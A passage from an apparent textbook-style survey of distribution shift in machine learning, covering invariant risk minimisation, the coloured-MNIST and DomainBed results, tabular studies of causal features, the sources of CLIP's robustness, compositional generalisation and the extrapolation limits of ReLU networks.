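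Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* that the method assumes a change of environment may alter the features but does not act directly on the target. The original version also assumes a linear relationship. Both assumptions can fail, and even when they hold, the method often selects no features. For example, if two closely related features each pass the test on their own, the two single-feature sets share no feature, so the method returns the empty set. The number of subsets to search is also a problem, since 20 features have about a million subsets and 40 have about a trillion. Godon and colleagues avoid this search by considering only targets that depend on yes-or-no rules joined by "and", which they can test one rule at a time.

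Another weakness is that even the correct subset can fail a test for equal errors. The dose fails it in the clinics example, because its predictions have errors with variance 10 in one clinic and 20 in the other. With photographs there is no sensible subset to find, since no single pixel causes an image to show a cow.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore looked for an invariant representation instead of an invariant subset. A network Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) requires that the same w be the best classifier in every training environment:

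minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) for every e

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. The problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains a minimisation of its own. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at the number 1 and replace the constraints with a penalty, a version they call IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × ‖∇Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ), with the gradient ∇ taken with respect to w at w = 1

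The number w multiplies the model's output, and the gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes. When the gradient is zero at w = 1, no small change in w would reduce the loss in that environment. A model that uses only the blood test needs a coefficient of 0.95 in one clinic and 0.98 in the other, so any single coefficient leaves a nonzero gradient in at least one of them. A model that uses only the dose has a zero gradient in both. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. When λ is zero, the method is ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation*, which reduces the average loss over all the training data.

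### Coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that identified every digit correctly would still predict the label correctly only 75 percent of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent in the test environment.

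| Model | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75 | 75 |

Ordinary training produced a model that relied mostly on colour and did much worse than chance at test. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower in training and about 50 points higher at test. The two training environments together showed that colour was unreliable, because colour matched the label 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other, while the digit matched it 75 percent of the time in both. Ordinary training pools the images and so discards the record of which environment each came from. This is a small but clear case for the training claim, because the objective had to change before the network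 used information that was already in the data.

Later experiments make the case look weaker. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) adapted IRM to a different colouring scheme and found it no better than ordinary training, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRMv1 fails most visibly when colour is the stable cue and the digit is unstable. The results also depend on sample size. In a version of the task from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), with 500 training images, ordinary training scored 69 percent at test, IRM 72 and a greyscale model 82. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90, 91 and 93.

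Training data can also discourage shortcuts without a penalty or other special objective. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested several standard methods on coloured digits. Adding another environment in which colour had its usual relationship to the label left their accuracy on reversed colours far below their accuracy elsewhere. When the added environment had reversed colours, most of the difference disappeared, because a shortcut that fails on some of the training data is a poor way to reduce the training loss.

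### How many environments invariance needs

Two environments were enough for coloured digits because there was only one shortcut. Suppose instead that the label y is +1 or −1 and there are two shortcut cues, A and B. In one environment, A is 2y plus noise and B is y plus noise. The other environment has these coefficients swapped. Each cue is unstable, but their sum is 3y plus noise in both environments. A model that uses A + B therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and it predicts better than one that uses only the causes. It will fail if both cues later reverse. A third environment, where both cues equal y plus noise, would show that the sum is unstable.

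Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved the general version in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In a linear setting of this kind, the number of training environments must exceed the number of shortcut features; otherwise, IRM can prefer a model that uses shortcuts. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee for linear models that requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently diverse environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of separate features it keeps. For ten inputs and a rank of five, that is more than seven environments. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments had often sufficed in their experiments.

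They could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear models, which include all deep networks. Rosenfeld and co-authors then showed how such a guarantee can fail by constructing a nonlinear representation that uses the stable features on inputs like those in training and shortcuts on all other inputs. Its penalty is almost zero, yet on a sufficiently different test environment it does as badly as ordinary training. The penalty measures invariance only where there are training data, so training with it has the same underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in ordinary training.

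### Photographs from new domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, soon tested it and competing algorithms on images. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets and nine algorithms. Each dataset contains images from several domains. In one dataset, for example, a model trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons and must then recognise the same kinds of objects in sketches.

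Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were mainly concerned with *model selection*, the choice among the many versions of a model that different settings produce. Choosing by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains favours shortcuts, because shortcuts work there, while choosing by accuracy on the test domain uses information that developers would not have in practice. Earlier papers had handled this differently, so their results could not be compared fairly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and ran every algorithm under three rules, which judged models on held-back data from the training domains, on each training domain left out in turn, or on data from the test domain. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best published results across all the datasets.

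*Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists accuracies on photographs of wild animals from four camera locations, with each location serving in turn as the test domain. Ordinary training averages 53.0 percent, IRM 50.5 and Mixup, which trains on blends of images, 54.4. A rerun of ordinary training averaged 48.6. The two results for ordinary training differ by 4.4 points, more than the 3.9 points between IRM and Mixup.

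IRM's penalty also addresses only some of the shifts in DomainBed. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where test inputs come from a region that training never covered, from *correlation shift*, where a shortcut weakens or reverses. Going from photographs to sketches is mostly a diversity shift, and reversing the colours of digits is a correlation shift. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* adds that the differences between photographic domains are harder to remove than colour, because they are subtle and spread over many features, while colour is a simple signal that changes strongly between environments.

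Some later methods with a causal motivation do report gains on DomainBed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, trained a network with one branch for the object and another for the domain, and found that it compared favourably with the best existing methods. But their method also randomly alters the style of training images, which gives the network more varied data whether or not the causal analysis is right.

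WILDS, a benchmark Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, added distribution shifts that arise in real use. Its ten datasets include tissue slides from a new hospital, wildlife photographs from new cameras and satellite images from later years. Models did substantially worse outside their training domains than inside them. The specialised training methods of the time did not close the gap, so DomainBed's results were not limited to artificial image collections.

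### Sixteen tabular tasks

Image experiments cannot directly test whether relying on causes helps a model generalise, because nobody knows which features a network has extracted or whether they are causes. Tabular data has named columns, so researchers can judge which ones are likely causes of the target. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and compared models trained only on the causes with models trained on all the columns.

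They sorted the columns by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The *arguably causal* set included these features, plus those whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain and those that may be both causes and effects of it. Features that the target almost certainly affects were *anti-causal*. For diabetes, the causal features included education, sex and past smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

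| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Each dataset has its own domains. In the diabetes task, they are racial groups, so models are trained on some groups and tested on another. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main results, including tree ensembles, neural networks and IRM. They selected models by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains, as a developer without test data would have to.

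In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, allowing for the error bars. The arguably causal set came next and the causal set last. Causal models also lost significantly more accuracy on moving to a new domain in seven tasks, contrary to the theory that they should be more stable. They lost less only in the hospital mortality task, where the model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. The advantage of using all the features varied a good deal, with the plotted accuracies outside the training domains spanning roughly 20 percentage points for income and roughly one for diabetes.

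Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess inside the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly outside them. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy outside the training domains in all five tasks.

Automatic methods did no better than the hand-sorted features. IRM and four related methods, which Nastl and Hardt could run on eight tasks, never improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified at least one cause in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

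We should not conclude much from the performance of the smallest feature sets. Five columns out of 7,491 leave out most of the information a hospital has about a patient, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority label. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because many of them contain most of the columns, but they did not beat the full set either. Nastl and Hardt also dropped or added single features in case they had misclassified one, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only exceptions came from a task about whether students answer questions correctly, where models did better in new domains without the column for the skill being tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

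The results do not contradict the theory, as Nastl and Hardt emphasise. The theory's guarantee holds only if the table contains every direct cause of the target and the mechanism producing the target stays the same. Social scientists seldom expect either condition to hold. Small classes, for example, improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. The study also does not test the mechanism claim, because it controls which columns a model receives, and a model that receives only causes need not compute anything like the real mechanism.

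### When an effect helps and when it hurts

The clinics show why an effect of the target can be worth keeping as a predictor. For a model trained where σ² is 10, the best prediction is 0.09 × dose + 0.91 × reading. The table gives the average squared error of this model, and of one that uses the dose alone, when only the blood test changes.

| Blood test at the new clinic | Dose only | Dose and reading |
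| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in training | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| Ten times the noise variance | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Twenty times the noise variance | 10.0 | 16.6 |
| Reversed scale, where severe cases read low | 10.0 | 70.3 |

Because the dose is a weak predictor, the test's noise variance must grow more than twelvefold before ignoring the reading improves predictions. If most new clinics differ only a little, the causal model will do worse than the model that uses the reading in nearly every comparison. A single clinic with a reversed scale would still add more error to the model that uses the reading than its small gains elsewhere could offset in the short run. Which model is better depends on how often each kind of change occurs, which causal theory alone does not determine.

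Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, applied this reasoning to Nastl and Hardt's study. In a new simulation, a model with all the features predicted better than the causal model when the non-causal relationships stayed the same at test, but worse when they reversed. They also measured how much each feature's relationship with the target changed between domains in three of the real tasks. Many of the features whose relationships changed most were ones that Nastl and Hardt had called causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, while the relationships of many non-causal features hardly changed.

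Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or hidden variables influenced both the features and the target. Both explanations are plausible, since a person's place of birth affects income through many things the table omits. But if experts who consult the literature cannot reliably find the stable features, a developer who tries to predict from causal features will often choose unstable ones.

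Causal constraints can still help under some distribution shifts. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example in which a causally constrained model had a higher error than an unconstrained one on the training distribution, but a lower error after the correlations between features changed.

### Accuracy on the line

A broader reply to these null results concerns the benchmarks. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models and found that accuracy inside the training distribution strongly predicts accuracy outside it. On a suitable scale, a plot of one against the other is often close to a straight line. Many researchers took this to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, and that the way to improve accuracy on new distributions is to improve it on the training distribution.

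*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that a benchmark cannot show whether removing a shortcut is worthwhile if accuracy on the old and new data rises together, because it contains no shift strong enough to make models that rely on the shortcut less accurate than the others. In the blood test example, a model that relies more on the reading is more accurate at the old clinic. If the new clinic's test is slightly noisier, that model is more accurate there too, so the two accuracies rise together. If the scale is reversed, the model that was best at the old clinic is the worst at the new one.

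Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, and proved that the strong positive correlation then disappears. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a shift can do this if the non-causal correlations reverse or become sufficiently noisy. The last two rows of the clinic table show these two cases. When Salaudeen and colleagues checked the leading benchmarks, most still showed accuracy on the line.

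This is a strong objection to using the benchmarks as evidence against causal methods, but it is little evidence for them. If a dataset counts as well specified only when shortcuts fail on it, models that don't use shortcuts have an advantage on every well-specified dataset. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to proponents of causal methods to provide real datasets where the methods succeed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues list a few well-specified datasets and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical cases: predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system, and predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital. In older hospital data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively, so a model that learned this pattern would wrongly recommend sending them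 home.

There is also evidence that averages conceal harmful shifts in existing benchmarks. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched test sets for groups of examples on which models that did better in the training domains did worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some included more than half of the test set. Any search of this kind will find a few examples by chance, so the evidence is mainly the size of the groups and the similarity of their members.

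A text experiment in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows how an average can hide the problem. In training, a cue about actors usually agreed with the label. The test examples had no cue, a cue that agreed with the label, or a cue that contradicted it.

| Test examples | Ordinary training (%) | IRM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cue | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Cue agrees with label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
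| Cue contradicts label | 57.4 | 67.1 |

On an equal mix of the three, ordinary training would average 73.4 percent and IRM 70.4. A benchmark that reported only this average would rank ordinary training higher, although it is almost ten points worse when the cue is misleading. IRM is also four points worse on examples with no cue, where there is no shortcut to avoid.

These disputes concern a condition in Richens and Everitt's theorem, which applies to agents that cope with a wide range of shifts. Most of the benchmarks include only a few mild shifts, so doing well on them requires little causal information. The null results are therefore compatible with the information claim. They are stronger evidence against a popular form of the training claim, that adding causal constraints to the training objective should improve generalisation on typical data.

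### Choosing features with some data from the new domain

Researchers have recently moved from asking whether causal features are better to asking when a developer could know that they are. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why invariant methods often perform worse than ordinary training. The available domains usually do not determine which features are invariant, and even when they do, those features may predict poorly in the target domain.

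Their remedy is to use a few labelled examples from the new domain. Consider a model that predicts skin cancer from genetic predisposition, sun exposure and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in a population with another skin tone, and the other might too. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to two models: one that uses only the causes, and one that also uses the symptom that might not change. A developer can train both on the large old dataset and use the new examples to choose between them.

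For linear models, Kostin and colleagues proved that this takes a number of new examples roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' errors in the new domain. With far fewer examples, no algorithm can reliably pick the better candidate. To get within ε of the best possible error, a learner without causal knowledge needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of features. In favourable cases, a learner with causal knowledge needs a number proportional only to d. For an ε of 0.01, that is a hundredfold reduction, apart from constant factors. Large shifts tend to produce large differences between candidates, so causal knowledge helps most where the shift is large, even if the knowledge is incomplete.

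The choice is harder without labels from the new domain. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes a system that uses summary statistics of the new environment to determine whether to use a non-causal feature. In the paper's simulations, keeping the feature was better when the shift affected one of the causes, and dropping it was better when a large shift affected the feature itself. Some pairs of such shifts produce the same summary statistics, so no rule based on them can choose correctly in both cases.

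Finding the right features is difficult even without a distribution shift. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) studied the *Markov boundary* of a target, which consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Once a model has these, all other features are redundant. In 3,450 simulated tasks with up to 1,000 features, giving models the true boundary reduced the median error by 35 percent for a simple linear method, 12 percent for TabPFN (a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables) and 4 percent for XGBoost (a tree method that already selects its own features).

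Wan and colleagues then replaced the true boundary with estimates from three causal discovery algorithms. One algorithm finished none of the tasks with 100 features within its computing budget, and the other two went no further than 200, below the range where the true boundary helps most. At 200 features, the most reliable algorithm's estimates improved the linear method in 98.9 percent of tasks but TabPFN in only 37.4 percent. The usual measures of how well an algorithm recovers the boundary penalise missed and extra features equally. For prediction, a missed feature usually does more harm, because a model can learn to ignore an extra feature but cannot recover a missing one.

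## CLIP: robustness from broad image data

Causal training objectives have seldom beaten ordinary training on photographs from new domains. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image model that beat earlier networks by wide margins on sketches, paintings and objects in odd positions. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web, without a causal objective or domain labels. CLIP is the best-known case of robustness from pretraining alone, but researchers disagree about whether it generalises to new kinds of image or its training data already included them.

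### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training makes the vector of an image similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, the task is to pick an image's true text out of 32,768 candidates. The probability that text j belongs to image i is

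P(j | i) = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two vectors, τ controls how much more weight the closest text gets, and the sum runs over all the candidates. A loss like this, which rewards matching pairs and penalises mismatched ones, is called *contrastive*.

To sort photographs of cats and dogs, a user writes "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and checks which text is closer to each image. The same method works for ImageNet's 1,000 categories without any training on ImageNet's labels, so researchers call it *zero-shot* classification. The best CLIP model of 2021 matched ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it was much more accurate on shifted versions of ImageNet.

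| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Ordinary test photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in a similar way | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions, such as paintings | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual poses and settings | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7 | 77.1 |

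The last row exaggerates the difference. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, and ResNet-50 is similar to ResNet-101. This selection does not affect the rows for renditions, sketches and unusual poses.

### Effective robustness

The comparison holds ImageNet accuracy equal because accuracy on shifted data usually rises with it, as Miller and colleagues found. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and proposed a measure that allows for this. *Effective robustness* is the accuracy a model gains beyond what the usual trend predicts:

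effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

The function β is the trend line fitted to standard ImageNet models. ResNet-101 is one of these models, so its sketch score of 25.2 percent is a rough value of β at 76.2 percent ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's effective robustness on sketches is then about 60.2 − 25.2 = 35 points. Most of the techniques that Taori and colleagues tested had not improved robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

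Training CLIP on ImageNet's labels removes some of this advantage. OpenAI fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image vectors using the ImageNet training set, which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points. Average accuracy on seven shifted datasets fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on renditions and 2.8 on sketches. The ImageNet gain must have come largely from patterns specific to that dataset, though the experiment did not identify them. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models become less robust after further training on ImageNet but remain more robust than networks trained on ImageNet alone.

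### Captions, loss or images

CLIP differed from earlier image models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of image in it, the captions, the text prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. Size was the easiest to rule out, because earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves the model on the same trend line.

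To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, which already had class labels. They trained CLIP with this text as captions and an ordinary classifier with the labels, using the same images. Both models followed roughly the same trend line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

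They also tried the reverse, keeping a varied collection of about 15 million Flickr images and discarding nearly all the language. They first trained a network on the images alone, by having it match altered copies of the same picture. It then learned class labels that a simple text search had found in 11 percent of the captions. This network scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the whole collection, captions included, scored 37.9 and 19.9, so the two had similar effective robustness. In a similar comparison, *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) found that ordinary classifiers with labels taken from captions can be more robust than vision-language models trained on the same data.

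The other two candidates also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness never rose by more than it would from mixing the model's answers with random guesses. Contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or no robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution.

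This is good evidence that captions and the loss are not direct causes, but it does not establish which property of the images matters. Varied photographs might force a network to learn features that also work on sketches, or the web might contain many sketches.

### Removing images that resemble the test

The training data make the second possibility plausible. LAION-400M is a public collection of images and captions that researchers use to train their own versions of CLIP. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1 percent of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04 percent for ImageNet's own training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised up to 69 percent of the sketches that had duplicates in the collection, but only 35 percent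 of those with no similar image there.

They therefore removed the similar images and retrained CLIP from scratch. They started with about 200 million LAION images and added the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they used an existing CLIP model's vectors to find the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. The remaining training data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They did the same for renditions and four other test sets.

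| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) | Renditions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Close to the test sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Close to the test renditions | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Close to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the training images closest to the test sketches lowered accuracy on the sketches by about 5 points. The trend line for ImageNet models predicts only about 14 percent on sketches for a model with this ImageNet accuracy, so the model still had an effective robustness of about 31 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

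They also pointed out a limit of the method. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the filter deletes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats and chairs, so the model could still have learned from those what sketches look like.

### Training on photographs alone

A year later, some of the same researchers closed this gap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They set out to remove every sketch, painting and cartoon, whether or not it resembled a test image. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the remaining images. They set the classifiers to 98 percent precision and kept only images whose category was clear, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the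 test sets, since some supposed renditions were photographs.

| Training set (57 million images) | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen images. The filter had also removed tens of millions of ambiguous images, which might have caused the drop, but the third row shows that putting back only clear renditions restored the accuracy.

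The two experiments seem to contradict each other because they removed different kinds of images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the filtered dataset from 2023 and found that at least 6.4 percent of it, or about 11 million images, still consisted of renditions. CLIP needs to have seen many sketches, though not close matches to the test sketches. Generalising from some sketches to others is useful, but it is a much weaker ability than recognising sketches after seeing only photographs.

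Some transfer from photographs remained. A score of 17.8 percent is far above chance, although any renditions the classifier missed would have inflated it. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given rendition accuracy, so they had learned something reusable from the photographs.

Sketches and renditions in the training data explain only part of CLIP's advantage. The model trained on photographs alone had the same effective robustness on ObjectNet and other sets of natural photographs as models trained on all of LAION. The 2023 filter also barely changed accuracy on ObjectNet, which went from 44.0 to 43.7 percent. But neither filter removed all photographs of objects in unusual poses, so the source of CLIP's gain on such photographs is still unknown.

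### Generalisation or coverage

Whether a test is out of distribution depends on the training data. ImageNet-Sketch is out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but much less clearly so for one trained on LAION. Effective robustness doesn't account for this difference, because it measures every model against accuracy on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes comparisons between ImageNet models and models trained on LAION problematic, and propose a different measure for such comparisons.

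Searching for duplicates is not enough to distinguish generalisation from coverage by the training data. OpenAI searched for them in 35 test sets in 2021 and found a median overlap of 2.2 percent, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The photographs-only experiment suggests that a better test is to remove a whole kind of image from the training data, retrain the model, and then restore those images in measured amounts. The model has generalised if its accuracy survives the removal, but if accuracy collapses and recovers as the images are restored, it depended on coverage. This test requires access to the training data and the money to retrain a model. The removed images must also form a clearly defined category, as sketches roughly do and "photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong" do not.

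An easier approach is to test on images that the web is unlikely to contain. CLIP reads printed text in images well, but in 2021 it recognised only 88 percent of MNIST's handwritten digits, compared with 99.75 percent for people. OpenAI gave this as an example of poor generalisation to images outside the pretraining data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was not robust to artificial alterations of images, and attributed CLIP's robustness to natural distribution shifts at least partly to overlap with its training data. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced an out-of-distribution benchmark for models trained on web-scale data, because older benchmarks defined out-of-distribution relative to ImageNet.

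The distinction between coverage and generalisation matters for the training claim, though not for someone who wants an app to recognise sketches. CLIP shows that ordinary pretraining can make a model robust to many shifts on which ImageNet models fail. At least for renditions, however, most of the gain does not require any representation of what a sketch and a photograph of a dog have in common. The 2024 experiments used small versions of CLIP, and the largest current training sets contain far more than 57 million images. Still, the relative loss on renditions hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would remove it.

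### New combinations of familiar attributes

Images from the web cannot cover every combination of attributes, since ten attributes with ten values each give ten billion combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports that even in LAION-400M, "tiny" rarely or never occurs with "seat", or "melted" with "apple". A model that has learned each attribute separately should still recognise a melted apple.

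Sketches of dogs are a new combination of domain and class if the training data contain photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals, but no sketches of dogs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested such cases with CLIP models trained on systematically varied data. The models needed training data from diverse domains to recognise either new domains or new combinations. In some cases, they did worse on a new combination than on a new domain. Training on sketches of some classes can thus make a model worse at recognising sketches of other classes than training on no sketches, perhaps because the model comes to associate the style with the classes it saw sketched.

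Uselis and colleagues studied simpler images, in which two attributes, such as colour and shape, could each take n values. They trained a network from scratch on only k combinations per value, then tested whether it could identify both attributes in the remaining combinations. With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was nearly perfect on familiar combinations. On new combinations, accuracy fell by about 78 percent for digits in a coloured version of MNIST, but by only 3 percent for orientation in another dataset.

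They then gave networks up to four times as many images of the same combinations, and accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 percent lower. This is limited evidence about the effect of scale, because each value appeared in just one combination. Networks could therefore infer shape perfectly from colour, and more images of the same combinations could not change that.

The more informative experiments increased the number of combinations. When networks saw less than about a tenth of all possible combinations, they did no better than chance on the rest. Between a quarter and three-quarters, they reached 60 to 80 percent. Above three-quarters, accuracy exceeded 90 percent on most of the datasets, and the networks' internal vectors had become approximately additive:

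vector(red circle) ≈ vector(red) + vector(circle)

An additive representation makes new combinations easy, because the vector for an unseen red circle follows from three familiar ones:

vector(red circle) = vector(red square) + vector(blue circle) − vector(blue square)

Uselis and colleagues proved that if the representation is exactly additive and the vectors for the separate values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. The mechanism claim requires this kind of identifiable structure. Ordinary training produced it, but only after the networks had seen most of the combinations, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

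Pretraining might supply the structure in advance. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINO (a family of networks pretrained on images without captions) by training small classifiers on their fixed vectors. When the classifiers saw two combinations per attribute value, the best model exceeded 90 percent accuracy on at least one attribute in every dataset. CLIP was strongest on colour, and the newer version of DINO was strongest on shape and orientation. All the pretrained networks did better than one trained from scratch, but none was close to perfect on every attribute. They all improved when the classifiers saw more combinations.

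## Fitting a curve and extrapolating beyond the training range

When the target function maps one number to another, we can write it down and see exactly where a network's outputs depart from it, which we can't do for the function an image classifier should compute. A network can fit a curve closely throughout its training range and be badly wrong just beyond it, because the network's graph has a different form from the curve's.

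### Straight pieces

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which turn an input x into max(0, wx + b), where w and b are numbers set by training. The graph of a unit is flat on one side of a bend and a sloping line on the other. A network with one layer of these units adds up their scaled outputs, so its graph is a chain of straight pieces with at most one bend per unit. More layers allow more bends, but the number is always finite, so the graph continues as a straight line beyond the outermost bend on each side.

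Suppose we train such a network on x² with examples from −1 to 4. A good fit ends in a piece close to the tangent at 4, where the curve has height 16 and slope 8. At x = 10 the tangent gives 16 + 8 × 6 = 64, but x² is 100. At x = 100 it gives 784 instead of 10,000.

A larger network does not solve this. If n equal pieces join points on the curve, each has width h = 5/n, and the largest error inside the training range is h²/4. Going from ten pieces to a hundred cuts that error from 0.0625 to 0.000625. The last piece has slope 8 − h, so the same increase raises the prediction at x = 10 only from 61 to 63.7, and the prediction stays below 64 however many pieces there are.

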